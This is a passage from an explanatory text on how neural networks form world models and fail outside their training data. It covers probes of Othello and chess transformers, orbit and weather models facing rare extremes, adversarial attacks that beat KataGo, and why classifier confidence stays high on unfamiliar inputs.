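Vafa and colleagues also trained five types of network on 20 million Othello games. The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict legal moves apparently made the transformer more likely to treat different boards alike.

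The researchers suspected that the transformer was grouping boards by their legal moves, since two boards can differ in several discs and still allow exactly the same moves. Among pairs of different boards, the transformer's score for distinguishing state was 0.46 when the two boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they did not. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the whole board, the network often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves.

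The transformer kept only what its task needed. To predict a legal next move, it needs to know only which moves are legal, and any further detail about the board makes no difference to its score. The rest of the board will matter later in the game, but the transformer receives the full list of past moves at every step and can work out what it needs then. It can therefore merge boards that have the same legal moves, for the same reason that the planning robot could confuse two rooms of equal value. The orbit network didn't need forces either, because it could predict the next position by continuing an ellipse. Neither network had to pursue the wide range of goals that would require a world model under the theorems of Richens and colleagues.

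*NewtPhys* (2026) found a similar gap in vision models that estimate gravity from videos. Gravity in the training videos always had its Earth value of 9.81 m/s², so a model could get its strength right by always giving that value. When the researchers varied the strength between 0.98 and 20 m/s², the models estimated gravity's direction about as well as before, but their estimates of its strength became much worse.

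Despite what the probe found missing, the Othello transformer had learned a good deal about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to identify which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer without the Othello training.

### Reading the board from inside the network

Other researchers had already found representations of the board inside such networks. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a smaller transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, and 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. When they removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network could not simply have memorised games.

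They then trained a *probe*, a small separate classifier that predicts some fact from a network's internal activity. (The inductive bias probe, by contrast, examines only a network's predictions.) Their best probe misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a simpler, linear probe was enough if it classified discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent. It was right on up to 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a linear probe that classified discs as black or white.

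A probe can pick up information that the network itself never uses. Both teams therefore altered the network's internal activity until the probe read a slightly different board, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors when judged against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests several other language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board.

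These findings are compatible with those of Vafa and colleagues because the experiments measured different things. Altering the board inside a network shows that the network uses it to predict legal moves, the task it was trained on. The inductive bias probe measures whether a network relies on the board when learning a new task from only 100 examples. Nanda and colleagues report that their linear probes needed around 100,000 training samples to converge. A network can contain the board in a form that a well-trained probe can read, even if other features, such as the set of legal moves, have more influence on what the network learns from a few examples.

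Networks may also have more than one way of finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computed the legal moves in earlier layers than the full board, although they had expected the opposite order. Few squares are empty by then, so simpler rules may be enough. Altering the network's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the network uses both methods at once. This late-game behavior does not explain the low scores on the inductive bias probe, because Vafa and colleagues ran that test on openings of only ten moves.

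In chess, the link between the readable board and the moves looks much weaker. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks, the best of which made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games. They then built an opponent that picks the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. Against a network trained on 16 million human games, this opponent provoked an illegal move in just under 40% of games that began with familiar openings and in 86% of those that began with 60 random moves.

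Balogh and Jelasity also examined illegal moves that networks made against an opponent trying to confuse the board probe. For networks trained on the three largest datasets, at most 19% of these moves would have been legal on the board that the probe read. In most cases, then, the probe could read information showing that the move was illegal, but the network made the move anyway. The researchers conclude that in most of their networks the readable board plays no causal role in choosing moves.

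### From ellipses to forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies three design choices that kept the orbit network from learning forces.

The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, which started out random. Neighbouring bins therefore began no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network had to learn from data which were close together. It learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read coordinates from the released network's representations of the bins, the R² was only 0.86. A network without accurate distances is unlikely to find an inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers.

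Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates, and found that they worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to accumulating errors. When a network predicts a long orbit, each slightly wrong position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and the predicted planet may eventually fall into the sun or fly off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

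These two changes improved the predictions, but the network now fitted ellipses. With a context window of 100 positions, a linear probe recovered the ellipse's size, shape and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. The third change shortened the window to the last two positions. The results then reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

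Newton's laws explain why such a short window helps. If r_t is the planet's position relative to the star at step t, M is the star's mass and Δt is a short time between steps, then approximately

r_{t+1} = 2r_t − r_{t−1} − GM r_t Δt² / |r_t|³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the star. Suppose GM = 1, Δt = 0.2 and the planet moves in a circle of radius 1. It was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The pull subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places. A network given only two positions has to calculate something equivalent to that pull to predict well, but one given 100 positions can fit a curve through them instead.

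The long window gave more accurate predictions, probably because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. A developer choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

This reply shows that a transformer can avoid the failure, but its setting was easier than the original. Each simulation had one planet, and the star's mass was the same in all of them. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the star's mass varied tenfold, and two positions are not enough to determine it, so a window of two would have been too short. The reply's evidence also comes from linear probes, which show that forces can be read from the network's internal activity but do not show that the network would use them in a new task.

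### Does someone have to know the law first?

Liu and colleagues chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's law needs only the current position and the one before. They also knew to probe for forces, and they acknowledge that their method depends on knowing what to look for. The inductive bias probe has the same limitation, since someone must specify the true state before running it. Both methods can check whether a network has learned known physics, but they are much less useful in a field where nobody knows the law.

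Later work has tried giving the network less specific help. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the binned coordinates and the long window but changed what the network learned. In one version, the network also had to predict the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this cut the average squared error in predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). The method still depended on someone knowing that angular momentum was worth predicting.

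Another version used no physical labels in pretraining. The network received positions relative to the star and learned to predict how its internal representation of each body would change from moment to moment. Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 25 force values per orbit. The average cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which would be 1 for perfect predictions, rose from 0.34 for the plain network to 0.54. A cosine of 0.54 still corresponds to an error of about 57 degrees, and the result comes from a single pretraining run. This version also predicted positions more accurately than a network with relative positions alone, but it conserved angular momentum less well.

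There is a theoretical reason to expect this kind of training to help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) proves that if a network perfectly predicts both the next item in a sequence and its own next internal state, that state must contain everything from the past that matters for the future. Such a network would have to represent two Othello boards differently if they allow the same moves now but lead to different games later. But the result does not imply that a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's laws rather than Kepler's, because an ellipse, the planet's place on it and the star's mass determine the future of a simple orbit just as completely as a position, a velocity and a law of force.

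Programs that search for equations can come closer to finding the law unaided. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) reports recovering the sun's inverse-square pull from the motions of 308 asteroids without assuming the final law, and estimating its strength to within 0.06% of the accepted value. The method builds its law from symbolic expressions, so it still depends on the existence of a compact formula.

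## How do specialist systems cope with rare or hostile cases in their own field?

The orbit experiment gave a network a new task, calculating forces. But a specialist system can also fail at the task its developers trained it for when a case is unlike those in its training data. Such cases can arise by chance, like a storm stronger than any on record, or because an opponent searches for them. Researchers have tested specialist systems on rare cases in weather forecasting and on hostile cases in the board game Go.

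### A weather model trained without major hurricanes

Physics-based weather models make forecasts by solving the equations of atmospheric motion. AI weather models learn from past weather instead. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They learn to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, typically six or twelve, then use each prediction as the starting point for the next. On average scores, they now match or beat the best physics-based models.

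Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, could forecast tropical cyclones (hurricanes or typhoons) stronger than any in its training data. Lower pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm. They took ERA5 data for 1979–2015 and removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly the level of a Category 3 storm on a scale of 1 to 5. This removed a quarter of the data.

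For comparison, the researchers trained one version on all the data and a second with a random quarter removed but every major storm kept. If the version without major storms did worse than the second, the smaller amount of data could not be the cause. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023.

All the versions did about equally well on global weather and on Category 1 and 2 storms. The version without major storms even predicted the paths of Category 5 storms about as well as the version with all the data, but it failed to predict their strength. Hurricane Lee, in 2023, gained 85 miles per hour of wind speed in a single day. The two versions that had trained on major storms forecast this about a day late, but almost all their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the version without major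 storms, Lee weakened at first, and nothing in those forecasts suggested that they were unreliable. In a later account of the work, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that this version's predicted pressure never fell below 980 hPa, whereas Lee reached 960 hPa in ERA5.

The pattern held across all 20 storms. When a forecast began after a storm had passed the 988 hPa threshold, the model predicted that the storm would weaken back towards the range in the training data. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

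The model's training data contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics. But those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones run on the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Wind speed rises markedly as pressure falls in the tropics, but the link is much looser in the middle latitudes, so examples from there did not help.

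An AI weather model can forecast storms stronger than any it saw in one ocean during training if it has learned from strong storms in another. Researchers trained two versions of a model, removing major storms only from the western Pacific or only from the North Atlantic. Both correctly forecast that Category 5 storms in the missing region would intensify, in many cases to well below 970 hPa. They were less accurate than the version trained on all the data, possibly because they had fewer intense storms to learn from. But for 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without major storms from that ocean did about as well as the full one. This surprised the researchers because the model could infer location from its inputs, so it could have learned that some oceans never have strong storms.

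One possible explanation for the original failure is that the model had not learned the physics of cyclones. To check, Sun and colleagues looked at a balance of forces that holds in real cyclones above the lowest layer of air:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here V is the speed of the wind around the centre, r is the distance from the centre, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, g is gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push of the pressure, and the right side is the outward effect of the circling motion and the Earth's rotation. Storms in ERA5 obey this equation. The forecast storms did not obey it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the model had trained on major storms. So the full version forecast Category 5 storms fairly well because it had trained on examples of major storms, not because its forecasts obeyed the physics.

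A more physically realistic model can even be less accurate. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Accurate AI weather models lack this effect, which the researchers traced to training data that leave out small, fast-changing features of the atmosphere. The AI model Pangu-Weather has separate networks that forecast in time steps of different lengths. Its 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but did not show the effect. Its one-hour network showed something much closer to the effect but gave useful forecasts for only 2.0 days. A developer choosing by accuracy would pick the less realistic network, as with the orbit networks that fitted ellipses.

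Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share FourCastNet's weakness, because those models learn in much the same way. But the researchers tested only one model and one kind of extreme weather, since each experiment required retraining the model from scratch.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied many more events without retraining any models. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records over land, though one heatwave can account for many of them because each point on the map and each time of day counts separately. The team compared the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi with HRES,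 a leading physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF).

The AI models mostly did better than HRES over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated their size. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

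Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. Each of these AI models produces a single forecast, and a model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average of what might happen. Suppose the temperature in five days is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the local record is 40°C. A forecast of 39°C is off by 3 degrees either way, so its squared error is always 9. A forecast of 42°C is either right or off by 6 degrees, so its squared error averages 18. Training therefore favours 39°C, and the model doesn't forecast a record despite a 50% chance of one. HRES simulates one possible future, so it can produce the 42°C.

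Scoring forecasts only on the days when a record fell can also mislead, because someone who forecast 42°C every day would look perfect on the days that reached 42°C. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. Zhang and colleagues ran further checks to address it. In one, they compared how many records each model caught with how many false alarms it gave. In another, they looked only at cases where both GraphCast and HRES had forecast a record. HRES did better in both.

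Averaging explains why the AI models forecast too few records, but it does not fully explain why HRES had smaller errors on the records. In the example, the forecast of 39°C has a squared error of 9 on days that reach 42°C. A single simulation that is equally likely to produce 36°C or 42°C has an average squared error of 18 on those days. HRES must therefore have had some other advantage. It may have had better information about those days, or it may have tended to forecast temperatures that were too high. The AI models' forecasts may also have been lower than the true average, which would support the claim of an extrapolation problem.

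Another possibility is that the reference data favoured HRES. Nobody measures the weather at every point on Earth, so researchers score forecasts against reconstructions, and these disagree about extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison for 2020 with both datasets, mainly for forecasts two days ahead. On heat and cold records, the three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all the models were scored against ECMWF's analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either dataset, so the result of Zhang and colleagues is more secure for wind than for temperature.

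### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that each represent one possible future. Weather services have long made physics-based ensembles, so AI and physics-based forecasts are now easier to compare. Wessel and colleagues tested two AI ensembles against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on the heat records of 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39–45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of the AI ensembles.

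However, this gap is weak evidence on whether physics-based or learned models handle records better. When the researchers applied a standard statistical correction to the physics ensemble, based on its errors in 2018 and 2019, its figure fell to 9–16%. The uncorrected ensemble's forecasts had mostly been too cool and too narrow in range, which weather services routinely correct. The AI ensembles still led on scores that also penalise false alarms. For the probability of a heat record three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24% better than the uncorrected physics ensemble, while the corrected physics ensemble scored 14% better than the uncorrected one.

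The AI ensembles also did better than the physics ensemble against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. At those stations, 50–52% of records were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. The study covers one year and one variable, and Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out limits on extrapolation.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in 2022, using thresholds further and further beyond the old records. When forecasting heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble at the old record and 55–62% better at a threshold two standard deviations beyond it (based on year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum). If the models could not extrapolate, their advantage would probably have shrunk.

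But much of this gain came from fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases where it did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. That is a very small sample, especially as several cases may belong to the same heatwave. The evidence that AI ensembles can predict when extreme heat will not occur is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can predict when it will. For cold, the AI ensembles also outperformed the physics ensemble in the cases where extremes occurred. For wind, the results varied between models, and some no longer outperformed the physics ensemble at the most extreme thresholds and longest forecasts.

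Even the older AI models may contain more information about extremes than their raw forecasts suggest. If a model is always 3 degrees too cool on the hottest days, for example, users can add 3 degrees. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied the same statistical correction to GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES before scoring them. In most settings, the AI models, particularly GraphCast and FuXi, were then more informative than HRES about extremes, including at record thresholds. The researchers fitted and scored the correction on the same year of data, so the result shows how informative the forecasts could be at best.

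Tropical cyclones remain harder for AI models to forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics ensemble on cyclones from several seasons. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms scored. But its predicted peak winds were too weak, while the physics ensemble's were closer to the reference data.

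The weak winds may come partly from FGN's training on ERA5, which underestimates winds in cyclones. FGN's storms resembled those in ERA5 even though its developers had later fine-tuned it on ECMWF's more detailed analysis. Although FGN made the storms too mild, it did reproduce the link between low pressure and strong wind. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in its forecasts and −0.88 in ECMWF's analysis.

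In a wider review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) were more cautious about AI models. They selected 73 peer-reviewed studies and concluded that physics-based models generally remain better at forecasting record-breaking events and the magnitude of very intense ones. They excluded preprints, and almost all the studies of records they found had tested models that produce a single forecast, so the review provides little evidence about the newer ensembles. Physics World reports that Zhang's group is now testing those as well.

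### A local record may not be a new kind of event

The heat results are compatible with the hurricane experiment because a record temperature may be new only for its place and month. For example, 20°C may break the January record in a town where it is normal in May. A model trained on global data has many examples of 20°C days, from that town in spring and from warmer places in January. It may also have examples of the same weather pattern bringing warm air to other towns. In the hurricane experiment, Sun and colleagues removed every major tropical cyclone from the training data, so the model had no similar events to draw on.

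Developers of AI weather models often rescale each variable by its global average and spread, so a temperature that is extraordinary for London can be an ordinary input to the model. A local record is therefore a poor guide to whether a case is out-of-distribution, because that depends on what else is in the global data.

The 2024 rainfall in Dubai was roughly twice the heaviest in the training data for the region, yet GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. According to Messori and colleagues, the researchers who studied the case attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data. The hurricane experiment showed the same effect under controlled conditions, where training on storms from one ocean helped with forecasts in another. Similar values in the training data are not enough, though, as the low pressures outside the tropics showed.

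Experience of ordinary weather can also help AI models predict one part of a record-breaking event and hurt their prediction of another. In December 2022, a cold front crossed the plains of the United States and lowered the temperature by more than 34°C in 12 hours. According to Messori and colleagues, AI models predicted the front's arrival better than physics-based models did three to four days ahead, but failed to reproduce the sharp drop in temperature. The researchers suspect that the AI models got the timing right because they had learned how fast such fronts usually move, but missed the extreme temperature change because it had few precedents.

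The heat studies did not remove any kind of event from the training data, so they do not show how an AI ensemble would handle a kind missing from all of it. The hurricane experiment used a model that makes single forecasts, so it does not show that an ensemble would fail. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers some evidence that a model can go beyond its training data. It tested StormGen, a model that generates rainfall, after training it without the 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen still generated storms in the excluded range. But the researchers had told it to produce an extreme storm, so the test does not show that it could tell when one was coming.

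Developers have several ways to reduce these failures. Giving rare events more weight in training can help, but only if the data contain some examples. Sun and colleagues suggest adding strong storms simulated with physics-based models, although inserting them into realistic global weather is difficult. Developers can also combine AI and physics-based models. During floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers used Pangu-Weather to supply the large-scale weather to a detailed physics-based model. Messori and colleagues report that this extended useful forecasts of the heaviest rain from 3 days to 8.5 days.

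### A weak program that beats KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. To choose a move, it searches ahead through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning.

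Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. While searching ahead, it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. It was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

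Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go, but it defeats KataGo by leading it into one kind of mistake. KataGo forms a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo fails to save the ring. More search helped only partly, as the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat any human.

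This result was surprising because self-play should expose a program to hostile opponents. In theory, idealised forms of self-play lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Researchers had also argued that among very strong players of games like Go, skill forms a fairly consistent ranking, so a player who beats a champion should beat an amateur too. But the adversary beat KataGo, which could beat any human, and lost to human amateurs.

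Other superhuman Go programs had the same weakness as KataGo, even though different teams had trained them separately. The adversary that beat KataGo also beat these programs without further training, having never played them before. Human experts also learned the strategy and used it to beat several such programs consistently, without computer help during the game.

An earlier adversary trained by Wang and colleagues had tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The team then wrote a rule to stop KataGo from passing too early and trained a new adversary, which discovered the ring attack.

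### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer was already using one of them. From December 2022, he started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions that showed the ring attack. KataGo stopped losing to the original adversary. The researchers then trained that adversary further against the improved KataGo, using only 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. It won as much as 92% of games with a slight variation on the same strategy.

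An adversary trained from an earlier starting point found a different trick. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 steps per move, which is enough for superhuman play, but it worked less well against deeper search. KataGo's developer added examples of both attacks to its training, but another adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move.

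For the second defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. But the next adversary in the series won up to 90% of games, and 42% when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. A separate adversary that had taken no part in the earlier rounds won 81% of games at 512 steps of search, using less than 5% of KataGo's computing power.

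This defence made attacks harder. The separate adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move, whereas the original adversary had won more than 90% at that level against a KataGo without this training. An attacker would have needed more computing power or a better strategy to win as often.

The third defence replaced the network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. This might make it hard to recognise that a long chain of stones forms a ring. The researchers therefore trained a professional-level Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly, but ring attacks beat it too.

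That result makes the network design an unlikely cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that practises against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, which is unlikely to build a ring attack and could not exploit one. Its method for judging whether a group of stones is safe can therefore work in nearly every practice game but fail on rings.

The failed defences also suggest that KataGo lacked a concept as well as practice. Human beginners can learn to defend against the ring attack once someone explains it, and humans find the later variations no harder than the original. KataGo trained on many examples but did not generalise from one variation to the next, much as Samuel's checkers program could not learn to recognise a kind of position through more practice. But this evidence covers KataGo only up to May 2024, and Tseng and colleagues think larger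 design changes might still produce a robust program.

### Cases from nature and cases from an opponent

A Go opponent can deliberately steer the game towards positions that a program misjudges, whereas hurricanes form regardless of what a weather model gets wrong. Suppose a program loses whenever a certain kind of position arises, which happens by chance in one game in 10,000. Like the rare condition in the medical scans, this weakness barely affects the program's average score. But an opponent who can bring about the position in 90% of games will win at least 90% of them.

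In symbols, let L(x) be the loss the system suffers in situation x. Against nature, what matters is the average loss,

E[L(x)], with x drawn from the natural distribution p.

Against an opponent, what matters is the largest loss,

max L(x), with x in A,

where A is the set of situations that the opponent can find and bring about. Training and ordinary testing both concern the average. They reduce the largest loss only if they happen to cover the situations in A.

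Tests on past cases predict future performance much better when the hard cases come from nature than when they come from opponents. A weather model that does well on the storms of 2018–2023 will probably do well on similar storms in later years. The atmosphere does not react to improvements in the model, so adding strong storms to the training data leaves fewer weaknesses for the next storm to expose. KataGo's perfect record against the original adversary did not show that it would beat others, because anyone could study the new version and train another adversary to find its remaining weaknesses.

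Even so, past weather is an imperfect guide. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that hot records over land are now falling several times more often than they would in a stable climate. Because of this distribution shift, cases that were once too rare to affect a model's average score now carry more weight. Forecasters can at least estimate the direction of the change from physics and recent trends, and choose tests that reflect it.

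An opponent must find a weakness and be able to reach it from a normal starting position. Finding one in KataGo took thousands of practice games and access to its network. A developer can make both steps harder by restricting access to the system or giving it more time to search. But an attack may be easy to repeat once someone has found it, as human experts showed when they learned the ring strategy and used it without a computer.

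## Why does a system often fail to notice that it has left its domain?

The weather model trained on data without major hurricanes predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken, and nothing in its output suggested a problem. The model produces only a forecast, with no estimate of its reliability. Many classifiers do attach a confidence to each answer. This confidence often falls on unfamiliar cases, but usually too little to serve as a warning, because it doesn't measure familiarity.

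### What a classifier's confidence measures

A classifier calculates a score for each answer on its list. A formula called softmax then turns the scores f₁, …, f_K into percentages. The confidence in answer k is

e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

These percentages always add up to 100, and there is no option for "none of the above". They depend only on the differences between the scores. Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs gives a photograph of a cat a score of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". Its confidence in "cat" is 98%. If a photograph of an aeroplane gets −4 for "cat" and −8 for "dog", neither answer fits well, but the difference is still 4, so the confidence in "cat" is still 98%.

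*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example of an aeroplane. An aeroplane looks nothing like a cat or a dog, but it may have a feature that separates the two in the training data, so a classifier may confidently label it as one of them. Confidence can therefore be high even when no known answer fits, because it only shows which one fits best.

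### Confidence far from the training data

A system's confidence can rise as inputs become less like its training data. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes whose scores differ by 2d, where d is the input's distance from the boundary between them. Its confidence is then 1 / (1 + e^(−2d)), which is 50% at the boundary, 88% at distance 1 and 99.995% at distance 5. If all the training examples lie within distance 1 of the boundary, the classifier is most confident about inputs far from any of them.

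Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that something similar happens in ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every score is a linear function of the input.

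When all of an input's numbers are multiplied by a larger and larger factor, the input moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to one it has left, and it must eventually stay in a single region. From there on, each score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-growing score pulls further ahead and the confidence approaches 100%. The proof covers almost every starting input, provided that no two answers have scores with identical slopes in that region. Identical slopes would be very unusual in a normally trained network.

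The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and a minimum. Hein and colleagues therefore ran a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They scaled up random noise, typically by a factor of about 8, until a classifier was 99.9% confident about it. They then forced the values back into the permitted range, which made each result a valid but meaningless image. The classifier was still more than 95% confident about 99.9% of these images.

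Ordinary photographs of things a classifier wasn't trained to recognize have a milder effect. The same classifier's average confidence fell from 95% on new CIFAR-10 images to 80% on photographs of house numbers. At 80% confidence, about four in five answers should be right, but all of its answers on the house numbers were wrong.

Hein and colleagues reduced the problem by including noise images in training and penalising confident answers on them. This cut average confidence on house numbers to 26% without making the classifier less accurate on its own task. But on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other objects, confidence stayed at 76%. The remedy worked best on images very different from the training data, which are also the easiest for a person to spot.

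Some designs avoid this flaw. In a radial basis function network, the scores fade towards zero as an input moves away from the training examples, so the confidence approaches an even split between the answers. Hein and colleagues proved this too, but they had no equivalent guarantee for the networks people use in practice.

### Calibration under growing shift

Developers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant, chosen to make confidence match accuracy on held-out data. In the two-class example, a constant of 2 lowers the confidence at distance 5 from 99.995% to 99.3%, but at distance 10 the scaled confidence is again 99.995%. The constant is the same for every input, so it cannot lower confidence specifically on unfamiliar ones.

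*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how well this and other corrections survive a distribution shift. The team, at Google, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of strength. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased, whichever method they used.

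Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For an ordinary network, the gap was at least 29 percentage points on the worst quarter of the distorted CIFAR-10 test sets. Temperature scaling reduced this to 18 points. An ensemble, which averaged the predictions of ten networks trained from different random starting points, reduced it to 11. On ImageNet, the three figures were 16, 13 and 5 points. Five networks gave most of the benefit.

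Ensembles probably help because separately trained networks agree where the training data determine the answer and often disagree elsewhere, which lowers their average confidence. But the networks can also agree because they all rely on the same misleading cue. In the earlier example of the scanner mark, every network would rely on the mark, so all of them would be confidently wrong at the second hospital. Li and colleagues add that the networks' disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even on inputs that the data do not cover.

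Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify 10 classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes. Even with the best method, the classifiers were right less than 65% of the time when their confidence was at least 90%. They had to choose one of the 10 classes they were trained on, whereas MYCIN rejected the name of a bacterium missing from its vocabulary.

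### Why a likely input can still be foreign

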